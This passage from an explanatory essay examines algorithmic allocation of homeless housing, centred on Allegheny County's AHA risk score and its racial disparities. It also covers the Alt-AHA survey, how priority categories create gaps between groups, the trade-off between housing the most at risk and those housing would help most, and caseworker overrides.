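The AHA changed which homeless people got places in housing programmes, but white applicants still got places at a higher rate than Black applicants. Lingwei Cheng and three colleagues report both findings in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), which compares Allegheny County's decisions before and after the tool's launch. One of the four, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the tool's development, and another had commented on its methods. The county could comment on the draft but not block publication. If these ties influenced the study, they probably biased it in the AHA's favour, which makes its unfavourable result on race easier to believe.

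Cheng and colleagues used 6,542 assessments from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the launch. They included only single adults, because the priority rules for families and young people are more complicated. They also limited the analysis to Black and white applicants, who made up almost 97 percent of the data. They measured the service rate, the share of assessments that led to enrolment in a PSH, RRH or transitional housing programme.

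The county had scored its earlier applicants only with the VI-SPDAT. To put everyone on the same scale, the researchers used those applicants' old records to calculate what each would have scored on the AHA.

### Decisions followed the new score

Before the AHA launched, people with high VI-SPDAT scores were much more likely to enrol, while recalculated AHA scores were almost unrelated to who enrolled. The two scores ranked people very differently, with a correlation of only 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

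The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each fact about a person changes the odds of enrolling when the other facts stay the same. (Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4.) In simplified form, their first model was:

log odds of enrolling = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × score (after the launch only) + other facts

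Here *b* measures how much the AHA score mattered before the launch, and *c* measures how much more it mattered afterwards. The other facts included race, age, gender, disability, veteran status and chronic homelessness. The estimates were −0.01 for *b*, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.31 for *c*. After the launch, each extra point on the AHA raised a person's odds of enrolling by about 35 percent, so someone who scored 10 had about four and a half times the odds of a similar person who scored 5. The county intended this, but it shows that staff were not ignoring the tool.

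### The racial gap remained

| Service rate | Before the AHA | After the AHA |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| Black applicants | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Gap | 3.1 points | 3.8 points |

There had been good reason to expect the gap to shrink. Before the launch, Black and white people with the same VI-SPDAT score enrolled at similar rates, but white people scored higher on average, at 8.4 against 7.5. The AHA removed that advantage. After the launch, Black applicants averaged 7.1 on the AHA and white applicants 6.6.

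The tool's designers had forecast a large shift. The simulation by the Centre for Social Data Analytics gave Black single adults 76 more places under the AHA than under the VI-SPDAT, 203 of 415 instead of 127, which raised their share from 31 to 49 percent. In the data that Cheng and colleagues used, the Black share of enrolments rose from about 45.5 percent to 47 percent. The two sets of figures cover slightly different people, since the simulation included young people and other races. But the county had clearly been housing far more Black people under the old survey than it did in the simulation. The simulation combined VI-SPDAT scores with the priority rules planned for the AHA, so it didn't describe what the county was actually doing in 2019.

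Allegheny County Department of Human Services nevertheless says on its web page that the AHA "has been shown to improve equity in the allocation of housing resources". The department cites the Eticas audit, which tested the model's predictions before the county used them to house anyone.

The overall gap may hide some improvement for the people at highest risk. Cheng and colleagues fitted a second model that let the racial gap differ by level of risk, again using only people who had not taken the Alt-AHA survey. Adding up its coefficients gives Black applicants' odds of enrolling compared with those of similar white applicants, where 1 means equal odds:

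| AHA score | Before the AHA | After the AHA |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

On these estimates, the enrolment gap between Black and white applicants closed among people with the highest scores and opened among people with the lowest, few of whom get housing anyway. But the estimates are very imprecise, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how enrolment changed at any level of risk.

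The study was also too small to determine whether the overall gap changed. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the margin of error on the change at about four points either way, so even if the gap had disappeared after the launch, a simple comparison with the earlier years would not have been statistically significant. A gap clearly remained, but it is unknown whether it would have been wider without the AHA.

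### A second score for people with thin files

The AHA is of little use for people with few county records. Someone who arrived last month may have an empty file and a low score, however ill they are. The county uses the Alt-AHA for these people, which the Centre for Social Data Analytics built from old VI-SPDAT answers. The Centre first removed 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, including those on self-harm and on being attacked. It then used the same method as for the AHA to find which remaining answers best predicted the AHA's three original outcomes.

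The current version for adults without children has 27 questions. The VI-SPDAT also has 27 numbered questions, though several have more than one part. The current version still asks about debts and enjoyable activities, so a worker would ask Ruth about her choir.

Staff must use the Alt-AHA in four situations:

- the county's file on the person is less than 90 days old
- the person moved to the county within the last 90 days
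- the person has not lived in the county consistently
- the person is fleeing domestic violence, and so may have been unable to use services

They sometimes use it in other cases, and must record why. The software produces an AHA score either way, and the higher of the two scores determines the person's priority.

Suppose Ruth has just moved to Pittsburgh from another state, so her file is nearly empty and her AHA score is 2. If she takes the survey and scores 7, she goes on the list with a 7. If she scores 1, she keeps the 2, because the survey can't lower her priority.

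Using the higher of the two scores gives people an advantage if they are surveyed. If both scores were independent and spread evenly from 1 to 10, the higher one would average 7.15 instead of 5.5, and the chance of getting a 10 would rise from 10 to 19 percent. Among people who took the Alt-AHA, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). Most of these people had thin files, which make the AHA score close to meaningless, so the low correlation is less damning than it sounds. Many had AHA scores of 1 to 3, and for them the rule mostly replaced a bad score with a better one. The extra chance at a high score matters more when a worker surveys someone whose file is good.

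The designers expected staff to need the survey in fewer than 10 percent of cases. In January 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still estimated that it lacked enough data in about 5 percent of cases. But Cheng and colleagues found that staff used the survey in 18 percent of assessments after the launch. The rate was 24.5 percent for white applicants and 11.8 percent for Black applicants.

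White applicants took the survey twice as often mainly because the county knew less about them. About 18 percent of white applicants had files less than 90 days old, compared with 9 percent of Black applicants. The reasons staff recorded support this. For both groups, staff often wrote that the person hadn't lived in the county consistently or had poor data. They also often cited low use of services for white applicants, and for Black applicants they cited the lack of any client number at first contact. Low use of services isn't one of the four situations in which the survey is compulsory, so some workers were apparently deciding for themselves whose file to distrust.

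Among applicants who took the Alt-AHA, white applicants also scored higher, averaging 6.1 against 5.1 for Black applicants, and their Alt-AHA score was more often the higher of their two scores. The VI-SPDAT had a similar gap, which is unsurprising because the Alt-AHA's questions come from it. The designers had noticed that many people with jail records told VI-SPDAT interviewers they had never been in jail, and they had early evidence that these omissions weren't random, but the Alt-AHA still includes a question about how many times a person has spent a night in jail.

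Among people whose survey score counted, 30.0 percent of white applicants enrolled, compared with 15.4 percent of Black applicants. These percentages are imprecise because they rest on small numbers, about 67 enrolments out of 223 for white applicants and 14 out of 91 for Black applicants. (The paper's text counts 370 assessments in which the survey score counted, but the percentages in its table imply about 314.) Leaving this group out cuts the overall gap after the launch from 3.8 points to about 1.7, so a fairly small number of people account for more than half of it.

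Among applicants who took the Alt-AHA, part of the difference in enrollment between Black and white applicants reflects what they were eligible for. Before any adjustment, Black applicants' odds of enrolling were less than half those of white applicants. After adjustment for scores, data quality, eligibility and other characteristics, their odds were still about half, but the estimate became too uncertain to rule out no difference. Cheng and colleagues call the evidence "borderline".

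None of this makes the Alt-AHA unfair. Without it, a sick newcomer would rank below a healthier person with more records, and those newcomers are more often white. To find out whether the survey overcorrects for missing records, the county could check what later happened to the people who were not housed. If those who scored 7 on the survey came to harm less often than those who scored 7 on the AHA, the survey would be ranking them too high.

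Two people on the same waiting list can also have scores that serve different objectives, depending on how long the county has known them. Half of the AHA score now depends on the risk of further homelessness, but the county's FAQ still describes the Alt-AHA as a prediction of the three older outcomes. The Alt-AHA's AUC for homelessness is 55 percent, against 68 percent for the AHA.

### The pandemic, and what enrolment leaves out

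The AHA launched five months after Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order of March 2020 and a few weeks before the order ended in the county. The county had already changed its programmes to get people out of homelessness quickly, under pressure from the order and HUD's pandemic requirements, and service rates for both races were rising before the launch. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the racial gap narrowed briefly after the launch and widened again from about March 2021, but these changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

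The rise in service rates therefore shouldn't be credited to the AHA. Going by the published percentages, enrolments in the study rose from roughly 22 a month to 25, while assessments fell from about 135 to 117. More places and fewer applicants would have raised the rates whichever scoring tool was used.

An enrolled person has a case manager and help with finding housing, but may still be in a shelter. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) reports that paperwork, landlords' approval and arranging the move can take months, and that shelter use drops sharply only when people move in. If landlords turned away more Black tenants, the racial gap in who got housed would be wider than the gap in enrolment that the study found. The study also counts all three types of programme as the same result, so, like the Los Angeles figures, it wouldn't show a racial difference in who got PSH.

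### How categories create a gap

Eligibility affected who enrolled far more than the AHA score did. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a regression explains enrolment, the model with the AHA score, race and the period reached only 0.03. Adding age, gender and eligibility raised this to 0.28. White applicants were more likely to be chronically homeless (38.6 percent after the launch, compared with 35.4 percent of Black applicants) and to report a disability, while Black applicants were more likely to be veterans.

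The county's original plan relied heavily on these categories. It divided the waiting list for each type of housing into four priority groups, based on the score and facts such as chronic homelessness and veteran status. When a place came up, staff would look for somebody eligible in group 1 before turning to group 2, and within a group they would take whoever had waited longest.

In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically how such a rule can produce a racial gap even if staff treat everyone in a category alike. They compare two rules. Under *strict ranking* (their "hierarchical prioritization"), staff house everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, and so on. When too few units remain for a whole category, everyone in it has the same chance of getting one. Under *fixed shares* (their "weighted prioritization"),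 each category gets a set proportion of the units.

Let *B* be the number of units, *n* the number of people in a category, *A* the number of people in all the categories above it, and *s* the category's share of the units. Under strict ranking, a person's chance of housing is:

- 1, if *A* + *n* is no more than *B*
- (*B* − *A*) ÷ *n*, if the units run out within the category
- 0, if *A* is at least *B*

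Under fixed shares, a person's chance of being housed is *s* × *B* ÷ *n*, capped at 1. A racial group's overall rate is the average of its members' chances.

In a hypothetical county, 50 white and 50 Black people apply for 20 housing units. The priority category, such as chronically homeless people, includes 12 of the white applicants and 8 of the Black applicants.

Strict ranking gives all 20 units to the 20 people in the priority category. That houses 12 of 50 white applicants, or 24 percent, and 8 of 50 Black applicants, or 16 percent.

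Now suppose the county splits the units equally between the priority category and everyone else. The 20 priority applicants share 10 units, so each has a 50 percent chance. The other 80 share the remaining 10, so each has a 12.5 percent chance.

- White applicants: (12 × 0.5) + (38 × 0.125) = 10.75 people, or 21.5 percent
- Black applicants: (8 × 0.5) + (42 × 0.125) = 9.25 people, or 18.5 percent

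The gap falls from 8 points to 3. A lottery among all 100 people would remove it, because everyone would have a 20 percent chance.

The racial gap comes entirely from the decision to put one category first. No caseworker in this county prefers white people, and nobody's race affects their chance of housing once they are in a category. The equal split narrows the gap, but it leaves 10 people in the priority category without housing so that 10 people outside it can have some. If chronically homeless people are in the most danger, more of them could die as a result. If the category mostly reflects who has the right paperwork, the equal split does much less harm. Moon and Guha take the categories as given, so we can't tell from their model whether bias affected who got into them.

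The rules also respond differently when a category grows. Suppose the invented county has 30 units, and 5 people outside the priority category become chronically homeless. Under strict ranking, the units left for everyone else fall from 10 to 5, and their chances of getting one fall from 12.5 percent to less than 7 percent. Under fixed shares, those 5 people compete only with others in the priority category. This difference matters in Allegheny County, where the proportion of applicants who were chronically homeless rose by about nine percentage points among white people and ten among Black people after the tool's launch.

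However, categories can't explain all of the gap in Allegheny County. The share of applicants who were chronically homeless was only 3.2 points higher among white applicants than among Black applicants. Even if every enrolment after the launch had gone to a chronically homeless person, regardless of race, the gap in service rates would have been less than 2 points. The actual gap was 3.8 points. The Alt-AHA probably accounts for some of the rest, and chance may too.

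### Points or ratios?

Moon and Guha's other argument is about how to measure a gap. An official might subtract one group's rate from the other's, while an applicant might care more about how many times likelier the other group is to get housing. As units become scarcer, the two measures can move in opposite directions. These are the results of strict ranking in the invented county with different numbers of units:

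| Units | White applicants housed | Black applicants housed | Gap | White rate ÷ Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62% | 58% | 4 points | 1.07 |
| 20 | 24% | 16% | 8 points | 1.50 |
| 10 | 12% | 8% | 4 points | 1.50 |
| 5 | 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1.50 |

The gap is 4 percentage points with either 60 units or 10. But white applicants are barely more likely to get housing when there are 60 units, and 50% more likely when there are 10. If the county cut its supply from 20 units to 5, an official who looked only at percentage points could report that the gap had fallen by three-quarters.

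This happens because each extra unit goes to the category where the units run out. It raises a group's rate by the group's share of that category, divided by the size of the whole group. The first 20 units go to a category with 12 white and 8 Black applicants, so each unit adds 1.2 points to the white rate (0.6 ÷ 50) and 0.8 to the Black rate. Later units go to a category of 80 people, 42 of them Black, so each unit narrows the gap by 0.1 points.

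The ratio can become very large when hardly anyone from one group is in the top category. In one of Moon and Guha's examples, 40 percent of one group and 1 percent of another get a resource, so the ratio is 40. A slightly larger budget that raises both rates by one percentage point leaves the gap at 39 points but cuts the ratio to about 20. Fixed shares avoid such swings because every category gets something, however few units there are. In the invented county, the equal split keeps the ratio at 1.16 until there are enough units to house the whole priority category.

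Moon and Guha also applied the rules to Toronto's shelter population in October 2024, assuming the city put families ahead of single adults. Refugee claimants were more likely than other people to be in families. With enough housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, strict ranking would house 5.5 percent of refugee claimants and 4.4 percent of everyone else, giving refugee claimants a 26 percent better chance. If the city instead reserved 70 percent of the units for families and 30 percent for single adults, refugee claimants' advantage would fall to 13 percent.

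They argue that the ratio may be closer to how homeless people experience the system. That is plausible, but they didn't ask any homeless people, and an applicant is unlikely to know either rate. A third comparison, the share of people who would get nothing, makes the groups look almost the same, at 94.5 percent of refugee claimants and 95.6 percent of everyone else. The model is also deliberately simple. It covers a single round of allocation, and under fixed shares it leaves units empty once a category is full, which no real city would do.

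Whether the racial gap in enrolment in Allegheny County grew or shrank after the AHA's launch also depends on how it is measured. The gap grew slightly in percentage points, from 3.1 to 3.8, but shrank slightly as a ratio. White applicants were 21 percent more likely than Black applicants to enrol before the launch and 19 percent more likely after it. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

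## Should housing go to those most at risk or those it would help most?

The VI-SPDAT and the first version of the AHA both ranked people by risk. Neither estimated how much housing would reduce that risk. Someone at high risk may remain at nearly the same risk after moving in, so a CoC that wants its few vacancies to do the most good might house different people from one that wants to help whoever is worst off.

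In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2021) urges designers of allocation software to learn from the philosophy of local justice, which studies how societies have set objectives for sharing scarce goods such as organs and housing. At least five principles compete in homelessness services.

| Principle | Who goes first | Who has backed it |
|---|---|---|
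| Worst off first | The person in most danger without housing | HUD, in its 2016 and 2017 notices |
| Greatest benefit | The person whose prospects housing would improve most | Allegheny County, in part, since 2025 |
| Longest wait | The person who has been homeless or on the list longest | HUD, through the chronic homelessness rule |
| Equal chances | Whoever wins a lottery | Several members of HUD's 2014 expert panel |
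| Equal results between groups | Whoever brings the groups' rates closer together | Officials in Los Angeles |

Most real rules mix principles, as HUD's 2016 notice did. The strongest objection to putting the worst off first is that it can give a unit to someone it barely helps. Ranking by benefit avoids that, but it can pass over someone because local programmes are bad at helping people like him, which may be the programmes' fault. Time spent homeless is easy to check, but ranking by it rewards people for staying homeless. A lottery would give Ruth, with her lung disease, the same chance as someone in good health. Requiring equal results between groups doesn't settle who within each group should get the housing.

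### When the person at highest risk gains least

The *benefit* of housing is the difference it makes to one person:

benefit = risk without housing − risk with housing

Suppose risk means the chance of being homeless again within two years. Ruth and Dale now compete with a third invented applicant, Lena, who is 24 and has just lost her job.

| Applicant | Risk with no housing | Risk with RRH | Risk with PSH |
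|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | 90% | 80% | 15% |
| Ruth | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| Lena | 30% | 5% | 5% |

If the only vacancy is in rapid rehousing, Dale gets it under a rule that puts the worst off first. He would gain only 10 points, because he can't pay the rent once the help ends. Ruth would get it under the greatest-benefit rule, since she would gain 45 points and Lena 25. An official who wanted the best success rate would choose Lena, who is the most likely to stay housed afterwards. In 2016 HUD complained about providers who picked tenants for their likely success. Ranking by benefit is different, but a provider that records only its successes can't tell the two apart.

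If the vacancy is in permanent supportive housing, Dale gains the most, at 75 points, and the first two rules give the same result. Benefit therefore depends on the programme as well as the person, so no single ranking of people can capture it. CESTTRR similarly reported to Los Angeles that some people with high scores may do well with rapid re-housing, while others with lower scores may need permanent supportive housing.

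People also disagree about whom to favour. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public recruited online which of two households should get transitional housing and which should go to a shelter. Of 179 people who weren't told whom to favour, 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted result after transitional housing, and 67 chose the one in more danger in a shelter. The experiment didn't cleanly separate the best result from the largest gain, so some of the 94 might have preferred Lena to Ruth.

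Nearly two-thirds of participants who had already seen predictions of households' outcomes favoured housing those it would help most, compared with a third of those who hadn't. The participants weren't caseworkers, but a county that shows its staff such predictions could change the objective they pursue without anyone deciding to.

### Getting more from the same housing

In *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2019) estimated what St. Louis could have achieved by allocating according to benefit. They had records of 7,474 households that had received emergency shelter, transitional housing, RRH or homelessness prevention. They left out PSH. Their target outcome was a new request for help within two years, whether or not the household received help.

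They used a model that adds up many small decision trees to predict each household's risk under each of the four services. Then, for each of 166 weeks, they reassigned that week's households to that week's places to minimize the total predicted risk. This part covered 5,095 households.

| | Actual allocation | Lowest total risk | Nobody more than 5 points worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to ask for help again | 43.7% | 31.9% | 37.4% |
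| Households at lower risk than before | | 1,690 | 948 |
| Households at higher risk than before | | 1,662 | 972 |
| Households with the same service | | 1,743 | 3,175 |

The efficient allocation made almost as many households worse off as better off, and the total fell only because the gains were larger than the losses. In the last column, the researchers capped the rise in any household's predicted risk at five points, which gave up nearly half of the improvement. The cap also treats the original allocation as the fair starting point, so if caseworkers had been favouring the wrong people, it would protect those people's advantage.

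The winners had an average monthly income of $849, compared with $1,410 for the losers, and were more likely to have drug or alcohol problems. This suggests the greatest-benefit rule might also serve many of the worst off, but I would not rely on that because of how the allocation produced this result.

Prevention cut predicted risk by about 12 points more than any other service, while the other three differed little. The reassignment stayed within the number of places in each service but applied no eligibility rules, and it seems to have moved prevention places from tenants to people who were already homeless. Among households that had been renting without a subsidy, 60 percent ended up at higher risk and under 3 percent at lower risk. Among people who had been sleeping outside or in cars, 48 percent ended up at lower risk.

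Prevention can't help people who have already lost their homes, so Kube and colleagues treated about a quarter of St. Louis households as ineligible for it in their 2022 experiment. A response on Homeless Hub raised a related difficulty, that services normally offer prevention to people with lower needs and refer those with high needs to permanent supportive housing. Some of the 2019 gains therefore probably could not have been achieved.

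The estimate is also likely to be too high because the same predictions were used to choose the services and to measure the improvement. Suppose a family's true risk is 40 percent under either of two services, but the model predicts 45 percent for the one they got and 35 percent for the other. Reassigning the family would count as a 10-point improvement even though their true risk would stay the same. The model did predict the overall rate of return well (43.7 percent, against an actual 43.0), but that checks only its predictions for the services people received.

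Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, reduced this problem by learning their rule from people assessed in Los Angeles between 2015 and 2017 and testing it on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. Their data covered 63,764 people in all and, unlike the St. Louis study's, included permanent supportive housing.

Their rule puts a price on each type of housing, which stands for the good that a unit could do for somebody else. It subtracts the price from a person's predicted chance of staying out of homelessness and picks the option with the highest result. With invented prices of 30 points for RRH and 40 for PSH, it would work like this:

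| Applicant | No housing | RRH | PSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | 10 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 85 − 40 = **45** |
| Ruth | 40 | 85 − 30 = **55** | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| Lena | **70** | 95 − 30 = 65 | 95 − 40 = 55 |

Dale joins the queue for permanent supportive housing, Ruth joins the queue for rapid re-housing, and Lena gets neither. Within each queue, whoever has waited longest goes first. The scarcer a type of housing is, the more a person must gain from it to qualify.

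| Rule in Los Angeles | Did not return to homelessness within two years |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.3% |
| VI-SPDAT cut-offs | 59.8% |
| Actual allocation | 59.5% |
| Greatest-benefit rule | 62.5% |

The difference between the actual allocation and the new rule comes to about 500 people a year. That is large relative to the effect of the housing itself, which had improved results by only 5.2 points. The extra 3.1 points are about what a 59 percent increase in supply would add, if the added units did as much good as the existing ones.

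Officials in Los Angeles judge fairness partly by comparing racial groups, and Tang and colleagues found that requiring the rule to house minority groups at least as often as white people barely worsened overall results (62.51 percent instead of 62.53). But a rule generally can't give racial groups both equal housing and equal results. When the researchers required equal results, the rule gave much less housing to a category that combined several smaller racial groups, because the model predicted that its members would do better than others without housing.

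They also checked whether their rule neglected the people at highest risk, as it would neglect Dale if only RRH were available, and found that it didn't. Risk and benefit had a correlation of 93 percent, so in these data the first two principles mostly chose the same people. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since someone with a 10 percent risk can't gain more than 10 percentage points. Part may be error, because both numbers depend on the predicted risk without housing, and if the model overstates that risk, both will be too high.

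The researchers didn't observe outcomes under their rule, so they used a second set of models to estimate the results for housing that people hadn't received. They counted a person as a success if the records showed no later shelter stay, safe haven stay or contact with street outreach, so someone who died or left the county would count as a success.

### Predicting long shelter stays

In an April 2026 policy brief, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services takes a different approach to identifying whom housing would help most. It reports that the median shelter stay is about two weeks, fewer than 10 percent of people are in a shelter 12 months after they enter, and a fifth of users account for 64 percent of nights. Most people would leave before staff could arrange housing, so the county built a model that predicts, on the day someone enters a shelter, whether they will be homeless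 for a long time.

Of every 1,000 people who enter, about 125 go on to long-term homelessness. If the county housed the 10 people the model ranks highest, about four of them would be among the 125. If it housed the top 100, about 31 would be. Choosing at random would do far worse, reaching about one in 10 and 12 or 13 in 100. But even with the model, most of the units would go to people who would not have gone on to long-term homelessness.

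Some of those errors are less serious than they look. Classifying stays as long-term requires a cut-off, and *Predicting Chronic Homelessness* (2021) points out that standard accuracy measures treat someone who falls one day short of it the same as someone who stays a single night. Counting the days that housing would save avoids this problem. Besides the 120 percent gain over the federal criteria, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services estimates on its web page that housing the people with the longest predicted stays would save 2.4 times as many shelter days per unit as housing the average shelter resident.

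Together, the two figures imply that the federal rule does little better than picking names at random. If a unit given to the average resident saves 100 days, one allocated by the model saves 240 and one allocated by the federal criteria saves about 109. The brief describes the first comparison differently, with the model preventing 2.4 times as many extended stays as "the current approach". If both versions are right, the county's own approach was also doing about as well as random selection, which would reflect badly on the AHA.

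Treating predicted shelter days as days saved assumes that housing ends shelter use for whoever gets it, which makes risk and benefit the same. Suppose Dale would spend 300 days in shelters without housing and 200 with it, while Ruth would spend 200 without it and none with it. Housing Dale would save 100 days and housing Ruth would save 200, but the model would rank Dale first. In the county's records, the drop in shelter use after people move in lasts, including among people with serious mental illness, people with substance use disorders and people leaving jail. The brief also cites randomised trials in support. The assumption is therefore reasonable on average, but it has to hold for the people with the longest predicted stays, who may be the hardest to house.

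Like the AHA, the estimates can also miss people who leave a shelter without finding a home. The brief calls homelessness "a short-term crisis that resolves on its own" for most people, but its evidence is only that they were no longer in a shelter. The figures also come from a single county.

The brief's case against the longest-wait principle is stronger. The federal definition of chronic homelessness identifies people only after homelessness has harmed them, and someone who stays on a friend's couch for a few weeks may lose their place in line, as Ruth did by staying with her sister. The usual defence of the principle is that people who remain in shelters are more likely to need housing. *A Rule Search Framework* (2022) reports that over 80 percent of first-time shelter users typically leave after a short time with very little help.

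But waiting can also mean losing the chance to help the people who most need it. In *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) study a mathematical model in which an official learns more about people's risks each month, while some people come to harm and can no longer be helped. If the monthly risk of such harm is 20 percent in one group and 2 percent in another, then after three months the official knows more but can still help only 51 percent of the first group, compared with 94 percent of the second. The researchers also show that early records may not be enough to determine the best time to act, however many people they cover. After two periods of observation, they could construct pairs of populations with identical records but different best times to act in 29 of 30 test settings. After four periods, they could do so in three.

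### Finding out who benefits

Nobody can observe the same person with and without housing. Comparing people who got it with people who didn't is misleading, because staff chose who got it. Suppose housing cuts everyone's risk of homelessness by 20 percentage points, and staff give it to people with an 80 percent risk while turning away people with a 50 percent risk. Afterwards, 60 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second are homeless, so housing appears to do harm. The researchers in St. Louis and Los Angeles adjusted for what was in the records, but they couldn't adjust for what only the caseworker knew. The county had the same problem when it retrained the AHA.

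*The impact of homelessness prevention programs on homelessness* makes a fairer comparison, using 4,448 calls for emergency financial help in Chicago between 2010 and 2012. Funding came and went unpredictably, so families who called when money was available were much like those who called when it wasn't. Those who called when it was available were 76 percent less likely to enter a shelter. According to NLIHC, the reduction was 88 percent for callers with below-median incomes, with no statistically significant effect for the rest. The money seems to have helped the poorer callers most. But the study covered people who still had homes, so it can't show who benefits most from PSH.

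A trial could measure how much housing helps. Tang and colleagues consider it unethical to deny housing to people in danger for the sake of an experiment, and note that results may take years. Researchers have nevertheless run randomised evaluations in this field, which J-PAL's *Reducing and Preventing Homelessness* (2020) summarises. But an average result wouldn't show whether housing would help Ruth or Dale more, so a trial would need enough people like each of them to compare.

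Wilder and Welle looked for a compromise in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024). Working with Allegheny County, they gave people with greater needs a higher chance of help instead of a guarantee. Their designs could often reach high-need people 90 percent as well as the best possible design, while needing at most about twice as many participants as an ordinary trial to measure the average effect.

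Lee, Sundberg and colleagues adapt this idea to waiting lists in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026). Staff would randomly assign each person to a queue, giving people at higher risk a better chance of the top one. Vacancies would go to the top queue first and, within each queue, to whoever had waited longest.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people apply for 40 vacancies. Half are at high risk and half at low risk, and they are split into two queues of 50. Only people in the top queue can get housing, and each has an 80 percent chance. Without randomisation, all 50 high-risk people would be in the top queue. In the experiment, the top queue has 40 high-risk people and 10 low-risk people.

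| Group | Homeless later, top queue | Homeless later, bottom queue | Difference | Benefit of housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 points |
| Low risk | 14% | 30% | 16 points | 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 points |

The last step divides by 0.8 because only 80 percent of the top queue got housing. Chance alone decided which queue similar people joined, so the caseworker's private knowledge can't distort the comparison. The experiment confirmed the county's assumption that housing does more for its high-risk applicants.

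To gain that knowledge, the county gives eight low-risk people housing that eight high-risk people would have had under the ordinary rule. Given these benefits, the ordinary rule prevents 20 people from being homeless later and the experiment prevents 17.6, so between two and three more people end up homeless. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on how unsure the county is. If it has good reason to think that high-risk people gain most, it is withholding housing from the people it believes would benefit most. If it doesn't know, the ordinary rule may also leave more people homeless than necessary, and the county learns very little from using it.

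A more limited version would randomise only among people with the same score. Nobody would then lose a place to someone with a lower score, and the county would set aside only the claim of those who had waited longest. But it would learn nothing about people whose scores are too low to get housing.

Lee and colleagues tested their designs on records of 2,317 people from a housing programme in a large US county. They simulated the results, assuming that housing helped everyone equally and, in their main tests, that there was enough of it for half of the applicants. The simulation therefore supports using the method to measure an average benefit, but doesn't show that it could identify who benefits most. The method also assumes that being in a lower queue affects people only by making housing less likely. If a long wait does harm in itself, the estimate will be off.

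### Is individual prediction worth having?

Predicting each person's risk costs money that could otherwise pay for help. In 2024, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt compared individual prediction with a simpler approach, in which officials choose whole units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, and help the people in them. In their mathematical model, individual prediction was better only when the units were fairly equal and the budget was large. If need is concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, an official with little money can direct help to those neighbourhoods without predicting each person's risk.

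In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) object to two of the model's assumptions. The model includes an extra cost for targeting individuals but ignores the cost of reaching people in different places. It also assumes that officials who help whole units already know which residents are best off and skip them, so the supposedly untargeted approach includes some individual targeting.

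They studied workers who go door to door to prevent evictions. Suppose the workers have a budget of 40 units, each visit uses 1, travelling to a new neighbourhood uses 5, and each neighbourhood has 20 homes.

| High-risk homes in each neighbourhood | Reached by visiting every home | Reached by visiting only high-risk homes |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 5, 4 | 11 | 20 |
| 20, 3, 0, 0 | 21 or 22 | 23 |

Prediction nearly doubles the number of high-risk homes that the workers reach when need is spread out, but it makes little difference when almost all of the need is in one neighbourhood. Mashiat and colleagues fitted their model to eviction records from St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the country, and found that risk was spread widely enough for individual prediction to help workers reach considerably more high-risk homes. They had expected need to be too concentrated for prediction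 to matter much.

Neither model closely describes coordinated entry, where a unit of PSH costs far more than a score and travel matters little because applicants come to the county. The simple alternative to prediction is a category such as chronic homelessness, but Allegheny County estimates that this category does hardly better than chance, so it is easy to beat. A plain rule, such as housing anyone who has spent a certain number of nights in a shelter, would be harder to beat. *Predicting Chronic Homelessness* tests such a rule against logistic regression and a neural network, but the county's brief reports no such comparison.

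Prediction can also find people who never ask for help. In Los Angeles County, California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* compared 10,672 people whom a model had flagged as high-risk in 2019 with 2,522 people enrolled in other prevention programmes. Only 42 were in both groups, partly because the model leaves out people who have recently used homelessness services, while most of the other programmes accept them. The comparison shows that the model finds different people, but not whether they would gain more from the help than those who applied for it.

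## When do staff set the score aside?

A score ranks applicants, but someone still has to fill each vacancy from the list. An *override* is any decision at that stage that departs from the ranking. Some overrides are formal exceptions that a caseworker has to argue for. Others are routine steps, such as skipping a person who can't prove a disability, and staff may not think of these as overrides.

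In a hypothetical example, a permanent supportive housing building for disabled people over 50 has one vacancy, and a matcher starts at the top of the list.

| Place on the list | What happened | Who decided | Whose aim it served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, until last week | Nobody could reach Gus for 45 days, so staff took him off the list | Coordinated entry staff, under a rule | The CoC's, to fill units quickly |
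| 2nd | Hana is 38, so the matcher passed over her | The matcher, under the building's criteria | The building's funder's, to house older people |
| 3rd | Ivan has no papers to prove his disability, so the matcher passed over him | The matcher, under federal eligibility rules | HUD's, to keep PSH for disabled people |
| 4th | Staff referred Joy, but the provider declined her because of two past evictions | The provider | The provider's, to have tenancies that last |
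| 35th | A case conference put Ruth forward because of her lung disease | The staff at the meeting | Theirs, to prevent a death |

Ruth gets the home, and nobody considers the 30 people in 5th through 34th place. Gus, Hana and Ivan lost out under written rules, so whoever wrote those rules made the choice. Joy's and Ruth's results depended on what somebody thought of them as individuals.

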